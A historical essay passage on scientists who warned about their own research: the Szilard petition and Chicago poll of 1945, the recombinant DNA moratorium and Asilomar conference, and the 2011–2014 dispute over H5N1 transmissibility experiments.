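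Some colleagues objected to the wording, so Szilard rewrote the petition to gain more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. He dropped the phrase about annihilating cities and the comparison with German bombing. His request was now explicitly conditional. The United States should not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman should weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard also added a warning that rival powers with uncontrolled atomic weapons could one day put every city in danger of sudden destruction. He argued that America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint", and that breaking it would make the weapons harder to bring under control.

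Sources give between 67 and 70 signatures for this final version. Compton recalled Szilard mentioning 67, and the editors of Szilard's recollections counted 68 on a copy returned to Szilard in 1957. Gest, who searched the archives decades later, also counted 67 for Chicago, but the signatures are spread over several nearly identical sheets, which makes them easy to miscount. The best figure is 70, because the published list gives 70 names with their jobs. Writers who say 69 usually leave out Szilard.

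At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, another 67 people, including Gest, signed a different petition that asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Gest also found 18 signatures on a petition dated 13 July, which brings the total for the three documents to about 155.

The Chicago signers included Eugene Wigner, who had led the design of the reactors that produced plutonium, as well as research assistants, a technician and at least twelve people who worked in biology or health. The term "the atomic scientists" therefore covers people with very different degrees of involvement in the bomb. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed. The other five had warned Stimson that a surprise attack was bad policy, but that evidently did not commit them to a moral appeal to the president.

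### What 150 scientists voted for

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed some of their staff five possible courses of action, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels received 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff. He reported the following count to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945).

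| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way the military judged most effective for a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
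| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures, mainly because "a military demonstration in Japan" is ambiguous. It could mean an attack on a military target, limited enough to leave "full use" for later, or an explosion that Japanese leaders would see but that would kill few people. Daniels's summary does not explain which he meant, and the voters may have interpreted the phrase differently from one another.

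Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an army officer who helped to run the bomb project, took the first meaning. He added courses 1 and 2 and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added courses 2 and 3 in 1960 and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration first. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) counted everyone who accepted eventual military use and got 87%. The writer Greg Mitchell wrote in *On July 4, 1945* that over 80% favoured "a demonstration shot only". That is a misreading, because most of those people chose courses that allowed full use afterwards. Only course 4, with 11%, called for a demonstration only.

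Some conclusions do not depend on what "military demonstration" meant. Only 15% were content to let the military choose the method, and only 13% wanted to withhold military use. The other 72% wanted Japan to see the bomb's power and have another chance to surrender before its full use. The poll gives little support to Nichols's claim that the scientists generally backed the existing plans. Even if Hiroshima counts as the military demonstration, Japan had little time to surrender before the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

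Even the date of the vote is uncertain. Daniels's report, as now reproduced, gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Many histories give 12 July, which was a Thursday, and JF Ptak Science Books also places the poll before the Trinity test of 16 July. The 12 July date seems more likely, and if so, the scientists voted before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb.

### How officials stopped the documents

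Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to Truman, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton, who sent it to Nichols. On 25 July Nichols forwarded it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, and recommended sending it to the president with "proper comments", partly to keep the scientists' political activities within official channels. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

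The petition went no further. In a memorandum of May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson, who had kept the Interim Committee's records, gave three reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was abroad. The second reason is weak because the Panel, though it mentioned that opinions differed, had argued for the other side and had written its reply a month before Szilard finished the petition.

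After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves had it classified as secret again, and an officer suggested in a letter that publication might lead readers to conclude there had been dissent inside the project. The government did not declassify it until 1958. In 1947, Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* gave the public an influential official account. Gest notes that it quoted the Panel's reply but never mentioned the petition. For more than a decade, the public could read that leading scientists had seen no alternative to military use, but not that 70 people at one laboratory had formally asked the president for one.

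The Franck Report came out sooner, in altered form. Rabinowitch applied to declassify it in January 1946, during a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. An officer who handled the application thought the scientists wanted to show that they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The scientists stood to gain from looking far-sighted, but the original report proves that they raised those problems in June 1945.

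The censors required eight changes before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* could publish the Franck Report in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, finds that some changes concerned technical secrets, such as references to thorium. The scientists had described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and the censors changed this to a thousand, perhaps because the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other cuts had no technical purpose. One removed the statement that surprise use might destroy the chance of an international agreement. Another struck out a sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could read it only after finding an original copy in 2014. It expressed the scientists' fear that other nations would come to see America as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

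It is harder to establish whether signing the petition harmed the signers personally. Officials later drew up lists that divided them into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for administrative retaliation. The lists are some evidence of that, but they do not alone show that anyone lost a job for signing, because many people left the project after the war for ordinary reasons. Going to the newspapers would have been far more dangerous. The Franck Report warned on its first page that revealing its contents to unauthorised people was a crime under the Espionage Act.

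### Why Chicago and not Los Alamos

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its main tasks, while Los Alamos was still hurrying to assemble the bombs. Arms Control Wonk (2011) attributes the doubts in Chicago to this extra time and distance. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later admitted that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Germany's surrender removed the original reason for the bomb, but the Chicago scientists had more time to consider this. Army orders allowed them to discuss such matters only in groups of two or three, but some of the younger scientists held seminars anyway.

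In Chicago, Compton opposed the Franck Report but still forwarded it, and he passed on Szilard's petition and arranged the poll. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate the petition. Teller later said he regretted taking this advice, although Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along. Since nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos, the lack of signatures is poor evidence that the scientists there had no objections.

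Events at Oak Ridge suggest that spare time alone does not explain the dissent. Gest's group there had prepared large amounts of radioactive barium for bomb experiments at Los Alamos, yet its members strongly supported a petition when given the chance to sign one. Officers stopped the collection of signatures at Oak Ridge, saying the document hinted that the bomb was nearly ready.

Secrecy also kept dissenters apart. John Simpson, a young physicist at Chicago, did not know at first that Franck, Szilard and other senior colleagues were discussing the same questions he was. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in December 1944, once it was clear to him that Germany would not have a bomb. According to Makhijani, the authorities did not allow Rotblat to discuss his decision with his colleagues after he announced it.

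## The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s worked without the secrecy that had kept the atomic scientists apart. They described unfinished experiments at conferences and on summer courses, so a scientist who disliked another laboratory's plans could telephone to object. In June 1971, one did so after hearing about an experiment that a graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned to do with a monkey virus.

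Mertz worked at Stanford University for the biochemist Paul Berg, who wanted to know how genes work in animal cells. He used SV40, a virus with only a few genes, one of which can apparently turn a normal cell cancerous. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs a two-part plan. David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, would join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and see whether the plasmid's bacterial genes worked in animal cells. Mertz would put a similar hybrid into E. coli, the standard laboratory bacterium. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, and she could then return altered versions of those genes to animal cells to find out what each one did.

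Mertz's half of the plan caused the alarm. SV40 produces tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and E. coli lives in the human gut. A worker might swallow the bacteria, which was easy to do when people still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth. The bacteria might then settle in the gut, or pass the plasmid to bacteria already living there, and expose the person to tumour genes for years. If they also spread between people, they could cause a cancer epidemic that nobody noticed until long after it had begun. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

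Berg at first saw no reason to worry. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without getting ill, and that early polio vaccines had accidentally contained it without apparent harm. This was good evidence that the virus itself was fairly safe, but weaker evidence that a gut bacterium would be safe if it could keep copying the virus's genes.

### Pollack's telephone call

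Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, taught the summer course on animal cells that Mertz attended. On 28 June 1971 he telephoned Berg and told him to use a virus "that doesn't grow in a bug that grows in your gut". Donald Fredrickson, who later ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the call in his essay *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because it would be a disaster if one of the agents that laboratories were handling turned out to cause cancer in people.

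According to Time, Berg listened politely, but Berg himself told Discover that he was annoyed and had told the caller to go to hell. He then asked other scientists, including virologists at the NIH, what they thought, and decided he couldn't be sure the experiment was completely safe. That autumn he told his group to postpone the bacterial part. Jackson joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube in October 1971, but nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid into a living cell.

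Mertz had different doubts. As an undergraduate she had taken a course with Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who feared that governments or companies would misuse genetic engineering on people. She had not seriously considered the cancer hazard until Pollack raised it. She told Berg she would drop the experiment, and later said that she hadn't wanted to create "a monster that killed a million people". In 1972 she found a much easier way to make the hybrid DNA. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put it into bacteria, she answered that she had sterilised it instead. She probably gave up the chance to be the first person to clone a gene (grow copies of it in bacteria).

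Pollack has the best claim to have raised this particular danger first. He knew tumour viruses and animal cells well but was not making recombinant DNA, so he was a scientist from an adjacent field warning a builder, Berg. Berg then stopped, before any newspaper or official had heard of the experiment. Pollack risked little beyond making Berg angry.

Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was in a weaker position. He had found hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce by themselves, and he did not want to share them with laboratories that ignored the possible hazard. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples and listed the ways he could force Lewis to supply them. Lewis sent them the next month but pressed his superiors to require recipients of such viruses to agree to precautions, which the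 NIH eventually did.

General unease about genetic engineering predated either man's warning. In November 1969 two other insiders, Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith, who had just isolated a single bacterial gene at Harvard, used the occasion to warn the public about the genetic manipulation of human beings. In 1970 Berg discussed the social consequences of the new biology over dinner with Leon Kass, who soon published a widely read article on the subject. So Berg had already heard concerns about remaking human nature when Pollack called, but Pollack's warning was about a bacterium in Berg's own laboratory.

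### From one laboratory to the whole field

Berg asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. About a hundred scientists met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans, and no sign of extra cancers among the several million people who had received contaminated polio vaccine. Lewis came away less worried. Berg still argued that neglecting precautions would be playing Russian roulette with the health of people who depended on scientists' judgement. Francis Black of Yale replied that even if five or ten people died, the lives that cancer research would save might justify the loss.

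Afterwards Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed to it, though none was ill. This was mildly reassuring about the virus, but it gave no reason to trust the laboratory's containment.

By then the technique had become so simple that Berg's caution no longer protected anyone outside his own group. Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, had shown that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends will join any other DNA the enzyme has cut. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, and the combined plasmid multiplied in E. coli. Watson thought the procedure now "needed only a child's mind to master", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine *Distillations*.

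Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting in New Hampshire, although he had reportedly promised Cohen not to. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, Ziff and Sedat, asked the organisers that afternoon for a discussion of the hazards. The organisers, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, set aside about half an hour for it on the last morning. The participants still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to study the problem, and agreed to publish their request.

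Singer and Söll (1973) wrote in their first draft that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". A colleague objected that nobody knew whether they were, and the published letter used "may prove hazardous" instead. The letter appeared in *Science* in September 1973 and made public a concern that scientists had until then mostly raised among themselves.

At Singer's suggestion, the Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. Meanwhile, one of Berg's students, John Morrow, had worked with Boyer and Cohen without his knowledge and cloned frog DNA in E. coli. If frog genes could multiply in bacteria, perhaps any animal's genes could. Scientists were also calling Berg to ask for his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He asked whether they had thought about the risks and found that they hadn't.

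Berg and six colleagues met at MIT on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they published a letter that did so, with Watson, Boyer and Cohen among its eleven signatories. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work:

1. Making plasmids that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where the bacteria did not already have it.
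2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, since the animal DNA might contain hidden tumour viruses. Other recombinant DNA work could continue.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no group of scientists had previously adopted a voluntary moratorium on experiments in a new field. The physicists whom Szilard persuaded in 1940 had held back a paper but kept experimenting. No law enforced the biologists' moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it. Some signatories gave up their own work, including the virologist David Baltimore, who set aside studies of polio.

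Many colleagues objected, both to the restrictions and to the way Berg's group had announced them. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, feared the debate would alarm the public for no reason and bring harmful restrictions on all research. Watson soon called himself a "jackass" for signing. The Nobel laureate John Kendrew, by contrast, questioned the assumption that new knowledge is always good, because nobody could calculate the risks.

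### Four days at Asilomar

About 140 scientists returned to Asilomar on 24 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium and on what terms. Berg had chosen them for their expertise. Sixteen journalists also came, after promising to file no stories until the conference ended.

For three days the scientists argued about viruses, plasmids and laboratory strains. Watson wanted the moratorium lifted whether or not the group agreed on rules, and complained that they couldn't measure the risks. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, felt that virologists had too much influence and that the strictest prohibitions applied to people who studied bacteria.

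The organisers avoided the measurement problem by ranking the risks roughly and making precautions stricter as the estimated risk rose. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
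| Low | Joining harmless DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

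The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Air locks and gloves can fail, and people forget to use them, but an escape matters much less if the bacterium cannot survive outside the laboratory. Berg and his co-organisers expected such strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", though hardly any existed yet.

These rules allowed scientists to do the experiment that Mertz had abandoned, provided they used weakened bacteria and worked in a moderate-risk laboratory. The conference still ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

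The scientists might not have agreed on all this without the lawyers. Three of them spoke on the last evening, including Roger Dworkin, a law professor from Indiana, who told the audience that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He thought this elementary, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening", as he recalled in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978). He also advised them to err on the side of strictness in regulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. Berg remembered that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience".

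The organisers wrote most of the statement that night, and several told Dworkin the next day that the legal discussion had greatly affected it, though he doesn't identify any wording that changed. The published version makes the head of each laboratory responsible for telling staff about the hazards before an experiment starts, and it recommends regular health checks. A lawyer would have suggested both, but a careful biologist might have too. The discussion more clearly affected the mood of the meeting, because people who had been arguing over whose research was dangerous now had a personal reason to accept strict rules.

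On the final morning the participants received the 2,500-word draft at half past eight and had until noon to vote on it, section by section. People proposed amendments too quickly for anyone to write them down. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting, but nearly everyone else voted in favour of the draft.

### Was the alarm right?

The NIH, which paid for most of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains the biological levels. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. At EK2, only about one bacterium in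 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required scientists to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested a scenario very close to the one Pollack had originally feared. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that resembles SV40 and infects mice easily. With colleagues, they put the virus's complete DNA into weakened E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. If gut bacteria could pass on a tumour virus, these mice should have become infected. The results, published in 1979, showed no infection in any of the mice given bacteria that carried the viral DNA in a plasmid.

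Rowe and Martin did infect some mice when they injected viral DNA as two copies joined end to end and carried by a virus that attacks bacteria. This showed that recombinant DNA could open a new route for infection, as some critics argued, but the route was far less efficient than infection by polyoma itself. The mouse tests made the most frightening scenario of 1971 look very unlikely, but they couldn't settle every question because they used weakened bacteria and measured infection, not cancer.

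In February 1978 Berg drafted but never published a new letter, in which he wrote that more than 250 studies had shown no harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of that year. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary.

A few hundred safe experiments under strict containment were weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The later record is much stronger. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. If just 100 million of these experiments had each carried a three in 100 million chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would have been 95%. The average risk is therefore almost certainly lower, assuming that people would have noticed an accident. A few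 kinds of experiment could still be very dangerous even if the average risk is low, and scientists did not do the worst ones freely.

Berg and Singer had both warned about the kinds of experiment that started the alarm. They later concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all in these organisms were right, and Berg repeated this in 2004.

Watson went further and thought they should never have given the warning. By 1977 he was calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. His case was reasonable, since the 1973 conference had already found no human cancers caused by SV40 and the critics had no evidence for the later steps of the scenario they feared. But while use of the polio vaccine had in effect tested the virus on people, nobody had yet tested the bacteria. A seven-month pause in some experiments was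 a small sacrifice for finding out, especially when Berg's own laboratory had failed to keep SV40 out of its staff.

The guidelines hindered research more than the pause did, because they restricted it for several years. Berg and Singer defend them by arguing that officials could start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence came in. Officials did loosen them, and quickly by the standards of most regulation. Berg was less sure at the time. Asked on television in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said that it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know. Decades later, Baltimore thought that things would have been a lot worse without it.

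Charles Weiner, an MIT historian who interviewed many of the participants, criticised biologists in a 1979 talk for claiming that they had been acting politically when they voiced concern, but scientifically now that they called the risks exaggerated (quoted in Leber 2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*). He thought the public would see this as self-serving. He had a point about motives, since the same people now wanted the rules relaxed, but the results of the mouse experiments don't depend on anyone's motives.

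### Misuse, money and control

Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. Critics have complained about this ever since. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers excluded them deliberately, partly because time was short and partly because such applications were speculative and not imminent. Berg added that the organisers expected others to deal with these issues as they became pressing.

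This is a fair answer for human genetic engineering. In 1975 nobody could yet repair a human gene, and three days of argument about it would probably have left no time for laboratory safety. But it is a poor answer for weapons. The Berg letter had asked scientists not to make bacteria with new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, in case the bacteria escaped. Someone who wanted a weapon might make the same bacteria, and air locks and weakened strains would not stop them.

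The organisers also said nothing in public about a patent. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's inventions, read about the frog experiment in the *New York Times* in 1974 and persuaded Cohen that the university should patent the basic technique. Stanford filed in November, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the Berg letter. Reimers wrote to a colleague that scientists were asking about Stanford's motives in seeking a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow".

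Some of the objections to the patent came from people who had done the work. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had co-written the key papers, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow asked how Stanford could patent methods developed mainly with public money. Berg knew of the patent application before Asilomar and, according to a historian whom Yi cites, worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. When Helling asked Cohen about the application at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it.

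Cohen argued that he would not profit personally and that the university had a better claim to the income than companies did. The timing was also more defensible than it looks, because American law allowed only a year from first publication to file. The first paper had appeared in November 1973, so Stanford had to file by November 1974 or lose the patent. Patenting the technique also did not require anyone to do an experiment covered by the moratorium.

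Stanford also argued that it could use licences to make companies follow the safety rules, but Reimers had admitted in 1974 that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists. Yi sees little sign that licensing controlled anything, and points to the race to clone the insulin gene, in which a researcher at Boyer's university used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, apparently by mistake. The other participants should have been told about the patent before they voted. The patent also weakens Berg's later contrast between Asilomar and modern disputes "beset with economic self-interest". Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after the conference.

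The deepest disagreement was over who should decide. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the conference an open letter accusing molecular biologists of making a decision that belonged to the public. Alex Capron, another of the lawyers, told the participants that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments". Dworkin later compared them to foxes guarding a chicken coop. He also noticed that nobody at Asilomar seriously discussed giving up recombinant DNA altogether.

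Dworkin says the organisers invited their opponents, who stayed away. But according to Yi, the organisers only considered inviting Signer, Mertz's former teacher. He wanted to talk about eugenics and the control of research, and in the end they did not invite him.

Berg replied that the scientists won the public's trust because they had raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests and in front of reporters. Dworkin partly agreed. He wrote that courts and legislatures usually learn of a new technique only after it exists, and that he could hardly imagine a policy meeting happening earlier than this one. But spotting a danger early does not give anyone the right to decide how much of it other people must accept. Despite frequent calls for "a new Asilomar", Berg doubted that the method would work in later disputes, because in 1975 the scientists had agreed before an organised opposition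 could form.

Opposition soon formed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The objectors included two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the plan in a local newspaper, talked to Hubbard and Wald, and called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. He had quarrelled with Harvard before and enjoyed the hearing, where he asked whether the research was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. After a second hearing in July, the city council imposed its own moratorium, which lasted three months according to Distillations and six according to Leber.

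The council also appointed a board of citizens, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than a hundred hours of testimony and cross-examined experts on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions and a local committee to check that laboratories complied. Cambridge enacted the recommendations as the country's first law on recombinant DNA.

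Berg feared that city councils would stop the research before it had properly begun, and he spent much of this period travelling to meetings to dissuade them. In Congress, where members had introduced sixteen bills by 1978, he argued that controlling the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists. None of the bills passed. His fear of hysteria was reasonable, given the mayor's speeches. But the Cambridge board took longer than the scientists had at Asilomar and reached nearly the same answer, which is good evidence that non-experts could handle the question.

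Leber thinks historians have made too much of Cambridge as a model of democratic control, partly because Weiner recorded it so thoroughly. The practical effect was small. By the time Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, the NIH had relaxed its rules so much that the scientists could do their experiments in an ordinary one, and nobody ever used the new laboratory for P3 work.

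## Scientists against the H5N1 experiments, 2011–2014

The organisers of Asilomar had kept the deliberate misuse of biology off their agenda. By 2011 the United States had an expert committee on the subject, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advised the government on "dual-use" research, meaning work that could do good or harm depending on who used it. That autumn the board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

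H5N1 rarely passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could ever do so easily. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research because they give a pathogen a new ability. According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, a few genetic changes were enough, and the virus did not first have to mix with another flu virus in an animal such as a pig. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died, so the viruses may have become less deadly as they became more contagious.

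The results suggested that an H5N1 pandemic could begin in nature. They also meant that two laboratories might now hold a virus that could start one, and that skilled readers of the papers might learn how to make it.

### The first objections

Scientists had foreseen the general problem. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies put experiments that make a pathogen easier to transmit on a short list of work that deserved special review. Criticism of the H5N1 experiments began within weeks of the first news reports. In November 2011 Thomas Inglesby, a physician who worked on biosecurity, attacked the experiments in a radio interview.

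The NSABB made the first formal objection in December, when it advised the journals to publish the findings without details that would help someone repeat the work. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* follows board member Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who supported this advice. It also covers two epidemiologists outside the board, Lone Simonsen, who was worried as soon as she heard the news, and Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, who began to doubt that the benefits justified the risks.

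The earliest known critics were scientists in adjacent fields. They all worked on infectious disease or biosecurity, but none of them did experiments to make flu viruses more contagious. Pollack had objected to an experiment that was still being planned, but by the time anyone objected to the H5N1 experiments, researchers had already made the viruses. The board could only advise on what to publish, and it worried mainly that terrorists might use the papers as instructions. Critics later argued mainly that a virus might escape by accident.

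### A pause without a change of mind

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. Like the halt that the Berg letter called for in 1974, this one was voluntary and came from people who did the work, and it delayed their research in a competitive field. But Berg had asked for a halt because he could not rule out a disaster. The flu researchers maintained that their work was safe and valuable, and wanted time to explain this to the public and to let governments discuss it.

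Meanwhile, withholding details had proved impractical, and the NSABB had to choose between full publication and none. Its members met in Bethesda, Maryland, at the end of March 2012 to read revised drafts. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June.

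Imperiale told Undark that he found the public health case for sharing the data compelling. He also recalled sitting in an empty part of the airport afterwards, exhausted, wondering what would happen if something went wrong. The board had heard from officials whose agency paid for the experiments, which is a reason for some caution about its reversal. Still, the members had seen the full papers, and six of them voted no.

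The moratorium ended in January 2013. The following month the US government issued new rules for research on dangerous pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Later that year Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they planned similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus that had begun to infect people.

The Dutch government had used export regulations to stop Fouchier from publishing without permission. In October 2013 the European Society for Virology complained to the European Commission that this set a bad precedent. On 18 December more than 50 researchers sent the Commission their own letter. Grant reports in *European Researchers Urge H5N1 Caution* that they asked it to hold a conference on whether gain-of-function studies should continue.

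Simon Wain-Hobson, who wrote the letter, was himself a virologist, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reports his view that the work did not help develop vaccines or drugs, partly because nobody can predict flu outbreaks. Giorgio Palù, speaking for the virologists' society, replied that the letter missed the point, since the society had objected only to the use of export law and did not want to enter the scientific quarrel. By the end of 2013, some virologists were publicly questioning the experiments, while their professional society was defending a colleague's right to publish.

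### Was the knowledge worth the risk?

The critics' fullest argument, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014), appeared on 20 May 2014. It started from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code allows a risky experiment only if its humanitarian importance outweighs the risk and no other method would give the same benefit. It was written to protect the subjects of an experiment, but Lipsitch and Galvani argued that it should apply with even more force to research that endangers the public. Someone who catches an escaped virus on another continent, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, has not agreed to take the risk.

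Scientists who opposed the H5N1 experiments pointed out that an H1N1 flu strain that appeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009 had probably escaped from a laboratory. Estimates of the chance that gain-of-function work would cause a pandemic differed enormously.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an alternative. US funding rules already required that no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". If the question is whether H5N1 can become contagious in mammals, making a contagious strain may be the only way to answer it. Lipsitch and Galvani asked instead whether a safer method could produce the same public health benefit. That test compares the ferret experiments with everything else that might protect people from flu, including a universal vaccine that would work against many strains.

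Defenders of the experiments claimed two main benefits. The first was better surveillance. If scientists knew which genetic changes make a bird virus contagious in mammals, they could look for those changes in samples from birds and warn governments in time. Lipsitch and Galvani thought this would fail at every stage.

- **Prediction.** The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When other researchers put some of the reported changes into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses did not gain the expected ability to attach to human cells.
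- **Sampling.** Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported over 1,580 outbreaks of highly dangerous bird flu, involving more than five million birds. A leading public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds in roughly the same period, and most were over eight months old before anyone could look at them.
- **Response.** H7N9 was already infecting people and could spread through the air between ferrets, which is a stronger warning than a worrying genetic sequence. Yet most live bird markets in China stayed open.

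The second and third points are about the state of surveillance in 2014, which governments could improve, but better funding would not remove the first difficulty. Lipsitch had noticed an example of it while preparing a lecture. Virologists had once put a drug-resistance mutation into a common flu strain and found that it badly weakened the virus, which suggested that a strain with that mutation was unlikely to spread. But the strain kept evolving outside the laboratory until the same mutation became an advantage, and a drug-resistant version spread around the world.

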